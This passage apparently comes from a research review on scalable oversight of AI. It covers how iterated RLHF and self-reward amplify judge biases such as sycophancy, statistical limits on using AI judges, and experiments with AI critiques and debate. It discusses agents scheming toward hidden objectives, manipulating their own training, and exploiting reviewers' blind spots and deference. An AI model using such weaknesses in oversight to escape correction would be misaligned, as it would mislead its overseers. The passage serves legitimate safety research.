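With a moving reference, k rounds have the same effect as a single round with the penalty cut to β/k. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but these moves can add up without limit over many rounds. Even a rare flaw can therefore become common. Starting at 0.1%, the flawed answer would reach only 0.7% after one round, but 75% after four.

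A bias has this effect only if it is larger than the real difference in quality. If the judge overrated the flawed answer by 0.2 instead of 0.8, that answer would still score lower than the sound one, and training would make it less frequent, though more slowly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model, and pooling the preference data from all rounds so far, consistently led to less over-optimisation than the alternatives. A policy that continued from the previous round did not recover after over-optimising in the second round. But restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because each round begins from the same model.

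Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under this formula, a flaw becomes more common if and only if the average of exp(score/β) is higher for the reference model's flawed answers than for its sound ones. Comparing average scores is not enough, because the exponential weights the highest scores heavily. Suppose that every sound answer scores 0, while 95% of flawed answers score −0.5 and 5% score 1.5. Flawed answers score 0.4 lower on average. Training with a strong penalty (β = 5) makes them rarer, but training with a weak one (β = 0.25) makes them more common, because the few high scores then dominate the average of exp(score/β). A developer who tested the reward only with a strong penalty would therefore expect the wrong result from a weak one.

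Shapira and colleagues traced sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, to the comparisons that people make for RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one answer to another with probability P, its score should be higher by ln(P / (1 − P)). If people's preferences fit that model, agreement earns a higher reward than correction on average exactly when this quantity, calculated for the agreeing answer and averaged over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, is positive. The average can be negative even if people prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, it is slightly negative if they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth.

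Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took questions with known answers and added a false belief on the user's part. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses to choose from increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

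They also derived the smallest correction that stops the flaw from growing, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every flawed answer. In the toy case above, the amount is 0.5, which holds the flawed answer at 20%. But training then needs a detector for the flaw. It is feasible to build an imperfect one for agreement with the user because people know what to look for, whereas they don't know what to look for when the flaw is a blind spot.

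Shapira and colleagues see their results as some support for feedback from explicit rules or models, which might avoid the biases of human raters. But their derivation holds regardless of who gave the scores, so a model judge with the same bias would have the same effect. The case for AI feedback therefore depends on the judge having smaller or different biases.

### A policy that rewards itself

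In the extreme case, the policy is its own judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the policy already gives it, and the reference model is updated each round. With β = 1, the formula above makes each new probability proportional to the square of the old one. If three possible answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the leading answer rises to 66%, 87% and then 98% over three rounds.

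Fu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a process stabilizes. They track the average, over prompts, of the inverse of the probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer. In this example, it falls from 2 to 1.02 after three rounds. In their model, the influence of a poor starting point shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that the policy's most likely answer is always clearly ahead of the others and its probability never gets too low. But a single round can easily fail if the policy's probability is initially spread thinly over many answers.

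They describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. But the theorem concerns only how much probability the policy gives its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the example, self-reward raises accuracy from 50% to 98% if the 50% answer is right, but lowers it from 30% to under 2% if the 30% answer is right. The inverse probability improves by the same amount in both cases. This helps explain how self-reward can raise average scores on tasks a model mostly gets right while entrenching its regular errors. Rewarding agreement with the policy's own majority answer, as in the earlier example with eight samples, works in much the same way.

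### Where a bias settles

In the toy case with a moving reference, nothing opposed the judge's bias, so the flawed answer took over. Usually something does. Some of the old bias fades as the policy trains on new material, and some labels may come from people or tests. A second toy model includes both effects:

next bias = (1 − h) × (0.8 × bias + 0.1)

The policy keeps 80% of its bias from one round to the next, and the judge adds 0.1. In the model, anchor labels have no bias, and h is their share of the labels.

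With no anchor labels, a policy that starts without bias rises to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.24 in the first three rounds, and eventually to 0.5. It stays there because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. A policy that starts with a bias of 1 falls to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.76, and also ends at 0.5. Someone who saw only the first three rounds of this decline might conclude that more feedback would remove the bias entirely.

If 20% of labels are anchor labels, the bias settles at 0.22, and if half are, it settles at 0.08. Developers have to keep using anchor labels to hold the bias down. If they stop at 0.22 and go back to the judge alone, the bias rises about halfway back to 0.5 in three rounds.

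To see what else can happen, write a for the share of bias that carries over and c for what the judge adds, with c never negative:

- The bias dies out if (1 − h)a is below 1 and the judge adds nothing.
- It settles at (1 − h)c / (1 − (1 − h)a) if (1 − h)a is below 1 and the judge adds something.
- It grows without limit if (1 − h)a is above 1 and there is any bias to begin with, or if (1 − h)a equals 1 and the judge keeps adding more.

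If each round amplifies the existing bias by 10%, so that a is 1.1, anchor labels stop the growth only when they make up more than about 9% of the total. Below that, they merely slow it down. (A real bias cannot grow forever, of course. At some point every answer has the flaw.)

The closest published counterpart is *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025). They studied a model that generates data and is retrained on the items a verifier accepts. Their proofs use linear regression, which estimates the coefficients that relate inputs to an output. The verifier has its own estimate of those coefficients, which may be wrong, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

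Yi and colleagues proved that, if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate converges to the value built into the verifier rather than the true value. In the regression setting, each round closes at least a fixed proportion of the gap between the estimate and the verifier's value, apart from noise. The toy model has the same form, since 0.8 × bias + 0.1 moves the bias a fifth of the way towards 0.5 each round. We can therefore read 0.5 as the judge's own bias, which the policy gradually takes on. A stricter or looser filter changes the speed of convergence but not the final value.

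In their analysis, unlike in the toy model, a biased verifier can help at first. An estimate from a little real data is noisy, and discarding implausible items reduces the noise. The model improves as long as this gain exceeds the harm from the verifier's bias. If the bias is mild, progress later stops or reverses, and if it is strong, the model ends up worse than it began. The estimate converges to the truth only if the verifier is unbiased.

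Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. They then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. The best run scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving sooner or got worse, and without a verifier they got much worse.

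The theorem covers a fixed verifier outside the loop. If the judge is a copy of the policy, its standard for a good answer changes with the policy's, so the bias no longer has a fixed point to move towards. In the toy model, that would make *a* equal to 1, so an existing bias would stay the same and any bias the judge adds would accumulate.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) supports the role of h. It models systems whose outputs end up in their successors' training data, as when an image tagger mislabels pictures on the internet and a later tagger learns from the mislabelled pictures. The loop is more stable when humans label a higher share of the examples and when there is a smaller gap between how often a model predicts a label and how often that label is correct. Bias has also grown over rounds in experiments with language models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,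 cites one in which political bias intensified even though the researchers had prevented a general loss of quality.

### What a few true labels can correct

True labels are expensive, so it matters how much a developer can learn from each one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines a few true labels with many from a model, without assuming anything about how good the model is.

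Suppose a judge passes 78% of 100,000 outputs. Experts check 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 70% to be right. The judge passed 80% of the same 500, so it is about ten points too generous. Subtracting ten from 78 gives an estimate of 68% for the whole set. The experts' own figure was 70%, but the judge's labels suggest that the 500 outputs were slightly easier than the rest. As a formula:

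estimate = judge's average on the many outputs + average of (true label − judge's label) on the few

The second term cancels the judge's bias on average, whatever that bias is. The remaining error is random and comes mainly from measuring the bias on only 500 outputs. *PPI++* (2023) refined the method by using the data to determine how much weight to give the judge. If the judge is useless, its weight goes to zero and the estimate uses only the true labels.

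With unlimited judge labels and the best weight, each true label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

true labels used alone. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.33, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 5.3. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, express the same result as the share of human labels saved, which is about ρ², or 25% and 81% in these cases. They used it to compare machine translation systems, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic score differences for a pair of systems. Because ρ is squared, even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save labels. The method simply gives it a negative weight.

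We can apply this to the two critics from the start of the section, where the policy was right 80% of the time. The independent critic has a ρ² of 0.76, so 500 expert labels are equivalent to 2,100. The critic with shared blind spots has a ρ² of 0.26, so the same 500 are equivalent to about 670. Neither critic biases the estimate, but shared errors remove most of the benefit because the second critic passes nearly everything, and its labels give little information about which answers are wrong.

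The method corrects an average, but training needs a reward for each output. Knowing that a judge is ten points too generous does not show which of the outputs it passed are wrong. The true labels must also come from a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Training changes what the policy writes, so labels from an early round may not measure the judge's bias in a later one. A random sample can also easily miss a rare problem. If a blind spot affects one output in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that 500 labels will include no cases of it.

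### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want these savings when they evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on the savings in this case, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding any number of its labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of true labels.

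The theorem assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that the judge passes or fails it. It also assumes that evaluators pick the outputs for true labelling at random and want an unbiased estimate. Finally, it assumes that the judge's verdict matches the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these conditions ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so 1/(1 − ρ²) cannot exceed 2. Dorner and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better than prediction-powered inference.

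An example shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge would catch all 100 wrong answers and wrongly reject 100 right ones. Even then, half of its rejections are false alarms, and the factor is only 1.8. If the judge instead passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the factor falls to 1.25. If all 100 mistakes are false endorsements, the judge passes every answer and its labels are useless. The judge is 90% accurate in all three cases. Shared blind spots push it towards the last case because they lead it to approve the answers the model gets wrong.

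A judge with high accuracy can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by how often they agree with it. Two better models get all of those questions right plus some that the judge gets wrong, so that one is right on 85% of the full set and the other on 95%. The first disagrees with the judge on 5% of questions and gets a mark of 95%, while the second disagrees on 15% and gets 85%. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when the better models get everything right that the judge does. They cite earlier findings that real classifiers come fairly close to meeting this condition.

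In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of a pass or fail helped a little, and raised the factor slightly above two for a model about five percentage points less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so the same limit applies to newer judges when they evaluate models better than themselves.

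The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor for prediction-powered inference is four, and with a tenth as many it is 20. Proposals such as debate and AI critiques are meant to make judging easier in this way. Dorner and colleagues also mention training specialised evaluators and sampling more cleverly than at random. But when they divided the questions into groups and sampled from each, the judge's labels still rarely more than doubled the value of the true ones at the frontier. The theorem also applies to human labellers who are less accurate than the model, if better labels exist to check them against.

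### Findings that fail together

When nobody has true labels for a question, one alternative is to combine labels from several models. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to correct for the models' errors in that case. The method requires the errors to be independent given the true answer and features such as the item's difficulty. Models with a shared blind spot violate this condition. If independence is doubtful, the paper recommends collecting true labels where possible.

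Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which true labels are missing and the errors are probably not independent. Some developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research on making later, more capable agents safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Nobody can check this directly by putting the agent where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens, so the assessment has to combine many indirect findings, such as tests of honesty, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and readings of an agent's internal states.

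Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next agent is safe. The papers may all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading, even if each is careful and reports its own uncertainty correctly. Treating them as independent evidence would still make scheming look very unlikely.

For illustration, suppose there is an even chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if it is not. Ten independent papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, and in that case a scheming agent would produce reassuring results as often as a safe one, the probability is about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

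Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlation. The agents may share weights, training data or a reward model, the human reviewers may share biases, and researchers may reuse the same methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Findings can be related as a group even when no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every result that depended on this being impossible would fail together.

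Human research has correlated errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in safety research the correction may come too late, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They do not measure how correlated AI-written research is, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

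Existing oversight methods do not solve the problem of combining correlated evidence. Debate breaks a claim into parts that together imply it, as Alice's counts for two halves of a range imply the total. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and someone has to judge how far they depend on one another. Relying on a few key papers would make that simpler, but an agent would probably choose the papers, and people would have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw networks of probabilities to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think this might help. They also suggest testing agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are known, which would at least show whether the agents can combine correlated evidence when the answers are available.

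## Experiments in which AI critiques help human evaluators

In these experiments a model advises and a person gives the verdict. Most of them compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, but leave out the option of accepting whatever the model says. That option takes no human effort and is exactly as accurate as the model. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and a person with its help answers 71% correctly, the person may have learned a lot from the model but has still made the final answers less accurate than the model's own.

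### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some labellers also saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. These labellers listed about 50% more flaws than those without help and took only a little longer.

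Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted to mislead readers. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who had planted the flaws also checked the other critiques and judged 71% of those written with help to be valid, against 73% of those written without, so the extra critiques were mostly valid. Most of the critiques that aided labellers submitted came directly from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. Someone who simply accepted the model's list might have caught many of the same flaws, but the experiment didn't test this, because it compared aided labellers only with unaided ones.

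The same model wrote the critiques and some of the summaries, and it had learned both tasks together. Saunders and colleagues therefore expected that it could detect any mistake as a critic that it could detect as a writer. To test whether its critiques would state those mistakes, they had it write two summaries for the same request and chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how serious the criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

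Selecting summaries by the model's unwritten quality estimates gave better results than selecting them by its written critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. A model can apparently recognise a poor answer without telling the reader what is wrong with it. However, the gap varied by task, and critiques did better on addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues also note that a model may guess that an answer is poor from its style, without knowing of any particular flaw.

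The code critic that McAleese and colleagues built found many more planted bugs than contractors did. On code with bugs that contractors had caught in their ordinary work, raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own but were no more complete. People therefore improved on the critic's comments mainly by removing false alarms, and would usually not catch a bug that the critic had missed.

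McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. There was no ground truth to check the new ratings against, so some of the difference may come from persuasive criticism of sound answers.

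### Knowing when to defer

In their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues reported how well the model scored by itself. Participants chatted with an assistant about either MMLU questions or a story they had only five minutes to read.

| Accuracy | MMLU | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
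| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people who could question the model scored about ten points higher than they would have by simply accepting its answers, even when the model reasoned before answering. Only four people took part in each task, and they saw the right answer after each question, so they could tell which ways of questioning the model worked. They attributed their success to cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option separately and starting a new conversation in between.

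Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy was highest when participants asked the model nothing. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

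That strategy could produce results much like the real ones. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55%. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, they will score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76% without checking any of the model's claims. With a stronger model that already knows everything the person knows, the same strategy scores no higher than copying the model on every question.

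The transcripts are inconclusive, because people probably talk longer about harder questions. The strategy also can't explain the results of the story task, where participants had no time to read the story and the length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy. Participants in that task reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the text, which does check the model's claims.

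### When evaluators know the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The model's answer was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues expect evaluators of capable models to believe the same in practice, and this belief could bias them even if nobody shows them the model's answer.

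In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one of which the model got wrong. They gave a first answer, chatted freely with a GPT-3.5 model, and answered again. Half first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring to the model. Participants who read the arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase the gain in accuracy.

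Participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, but since they scored lower than the model alone, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones. They therefore lost about 1.4 right answers for every error they corrected. That is a net loss if both mistakes are equally bad, but it could be worthwhile in oversight, where letting a harmful output through may do far more damage than discarding a sound one.

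Participants who had read the two arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers only one question per participant. The arguments also had a downside, because the model was right three times out of four and people who trusted it less gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average.

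In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model's replies had supported the right answer during the chat, so the participant may have deferred to it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These methods work when the model is uncertain, but participants would find no contradictions if it made the same mistake however they phrased the question.

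Study 2 gave people more time and an outside source of information. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions each. For each question, participants read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools, which adds up to nearly 1,700 hours across the group. Half the participants also received six research questions, written by the same model to help them check its answer. Participants with these questions scored 73% and those without scored 74%. Deferring to the model would again have scored 75%, so neither group improved on it.

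The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and participants' notes suggest why. One reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. But failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know where to look, and the model's suggestions did not help much in showing people where to look. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

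Extra pay for right answers may have made some difference. The suggestions slightly lowered accuracy among the first 67 participants, from 74% to 72%. The suggestions had no clear effect among the remaining 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, but this group was small and had different instructions.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else. Their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answer. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if seeing the answer pulls everyone towards the model's own score.

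Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple forms of help and two-option questions, and say that a full debate or expert judges might do better. Their result is still in line with a meta-analysis they cite of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which human-AI teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

### How an assistant passes on its blind spot

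A change in which errors people catch may not show in their overall accuracy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 items with known answers, including tests of whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They had 416 raters judge the items and used the most common answer among three raters for each one. In one form of help, Claude Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons.

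On its own, Sonnet got 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. Raters without help were right on 127 of those 347, but raters with help were right on only 71, just over half as many. With help, they were also right on about 48 more of the items that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Always accepting Sonnet's answer would have given 65.3%.

In another form of help, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy rose to 64.5%, about a point higher than deferring to Gemini. But the share of Gemini's errors that raters corrected fell from 36% to 22%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 90% to 85% with Gemini's help and to 81% with Sonnet's. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help improved oversight.

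The raters didn't know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they were not just following its ranking. But when that candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Perhaps the model's arguments were more convincing for the answer it ranked first. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. On two factual datasets, the assistants also lacked the web search that the models had when answering alone, which may have made their advice worse.

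Even a critic that only points out real errors can do harm this way. Suppose a critic shares the policy's blind spots and catches 30 of every 100 errors, while a person would catch 37 without help. If the person searches as carefully as before, and is as likely to catch the errors the critic missed as any others, together they catch 30 + 0.37 × 70, or about 56. If the person searches less carefully because the critic flagged nothing else, and catches only 20% of what it missed, the total falls to 44. If the person catches less than 10% of what it missed, the total is lower than the 37 they would have caught alone, and if they stop searching altogether, it is 30.

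People tend to follow a model's suggestions on subjective questions too. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them, which moved the distribution of labels towards the model's. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Grading models against the resulting labels inflated the models' scores, for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

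So a label that a person has reviewed may not be an anchor label. Suppose a judge is ten points too generous, and a developer asks experts to check a sample of its verdicts to measure that bias. If the experts see each verdict first, and accept it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the judge will appear only five points too generous, and the statistical correction will remove only half of its bias.

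### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), raises the concern that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the AI every time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an assistant's output lead raters to defer. Raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. A fact-checking model working alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

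The model's confidence predicted its accuracy well, so Jain and colleagues gave people only the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. The raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the model. Using the human verdicts on these sentences and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Showing raters the model's reasoning along with its verdict helped them when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages worked better, raising individual accuracy from 71% to 79% when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. Showing them two opposing cases side by side, much like the arguments in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, neither helped nor misled them.

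The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence. This was clearly better than deferring to the AI, cutting errors from 12.3% to 8.7% while people checked only 15% of the sentences. Some of the gain may come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. Without assistance, more experienced raters in a later round brought the combined system to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

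Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves the model's confident errors unchecked. The model made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, so no person checked the other 125 or so. If a model is confident in its blind spots, this method will never reveal them.

The success may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers scored 0.3 points lower on average than always using whichever source scored higher overall. Yet a perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided raters would have scored 78%, well above either alone. The raters were still right in some cases where Sonnet was wrong, but the researchers had no reliable way to identify those cases.

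### Leverage in short paid tasks

AI assistance made human effort more productive in some of these experiments. Labellers found more flaws in about the same time, and a small amount of human checking improved a strong fact-checker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), however, tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

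The tasks also contain far more errors than many reviewers would see at work. In Study 1, where the model was wrong a quarter of the time, participants rejected about 1.4 right answers for each error they corrected. If the model were right 99% of the time and participants rejected right answers and corrected errors at the same rates, they would reject about 47 right answers for each error corrected. Always accepting the model's answer would then be almost impossible to beat on average accuracy, even if the remaining errors were the dangerous ones. Reviewers who rarely see an error might also stop looking for them, which is unlikely to happen to a participant who answers four questions in half an hour.

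According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so it is disconnected from how people oversee AI at work. A professional code reviewer knows the project and may have to fix any problems they miss. Paid study participants have neither that knowledge nor that incentive, so their results could understate what good reviewers can do with an AI assistant. But a professional who has seen the assistant be right for months may trust it more than a newcomer does.

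Better labels matter for training only if they lead to a better policy, which these experiments did not test. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve a policy trained on the results, because testing this directly was too expensive. Participants also often accepted the models' mistakes, even though the models had not been trained to exploit participants' blind spots.

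## Experiments in which humans judge AI debates

People with one AI adviser often accepted its mistakes. Debate adds a second adviser that wins by exposing those mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes the first experiments with human judges, in which Parrish and colleagues tried short debates, of one turn and then of two, on hard reading-comprehension questions in 2022. Neither version made people's answers more accurate.

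### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found the first clear benefit from debate. They gave human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and a question with two possible answers. The debaters stood in for more capable future AI systems. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations from the story, but could question both sides and decided when to stop.

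Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates and in 74% of consultancies with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 was not good at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). By contrast, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

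Judges also stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they extended the session. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Before any penalty, a judge who was 90% sure would score −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Although they were right 74% of the time in consultancies, they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping. The main reason was the penalty for extending a session, since consultancies lasted four rounds on average and debates 2.7.

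Michael and colleagues then looked at what had gone wrong in the sessions that judges misjudged. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. More skill should make the first problem worse and the second one rarer, though it would also help the dishonest debater. (Judges caused some of the errors themselves. In a third of the failed debates, they stopped after one round or straight after changing their minds, before anyone could reply.)

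In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories and questions but found that debate between AIs helped human judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

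Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were, using other models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because no opponent challenged them when they were wrong.

### The hidden text and the unreliable consultant

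Hiding the text from the judge makes debate look better than it would on many real tasks. The judge can do little better than guess at first, so almost any true information helps, and the debaters can provide it in verified quotations. One sentence from the story may be enough to refute a lie about it. But someone reviewing a long program may have every line and still not understand what it does, and quoting the program will not resolve that.

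Much of the benefit of debate in Khan and colleagues' experiment came from giving people information they lacked. A single consultant that had read the story raised people's accuracy from 60% to 78%, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate raised accuracy to 88%, so having an opponent added only ten points. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so people would probably have done better to accept such a model's answer than to judge the debate. In later experiments without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave model judges little advantage over answering alone.

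The other difficulty is that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. This imitates a bad case of RLHF and matches debate, where each answer has one advocate. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time, and consultancy improves as the consultant becomes more reliable.

If consultants in their experiment defended each answer equally often, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, the average becomes 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60, or about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate. Debate might still catch more errors. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and judges of debates are equally accurate whichever answer is right, they would catch 84 of the errors, compared with 60 in consultancy, but would also reject 144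 right answers instead of 108. The experiment therefore shows that an opponent protects people from an adviser that is wrong half the time, but not that debate beats the adviser they would actually have.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

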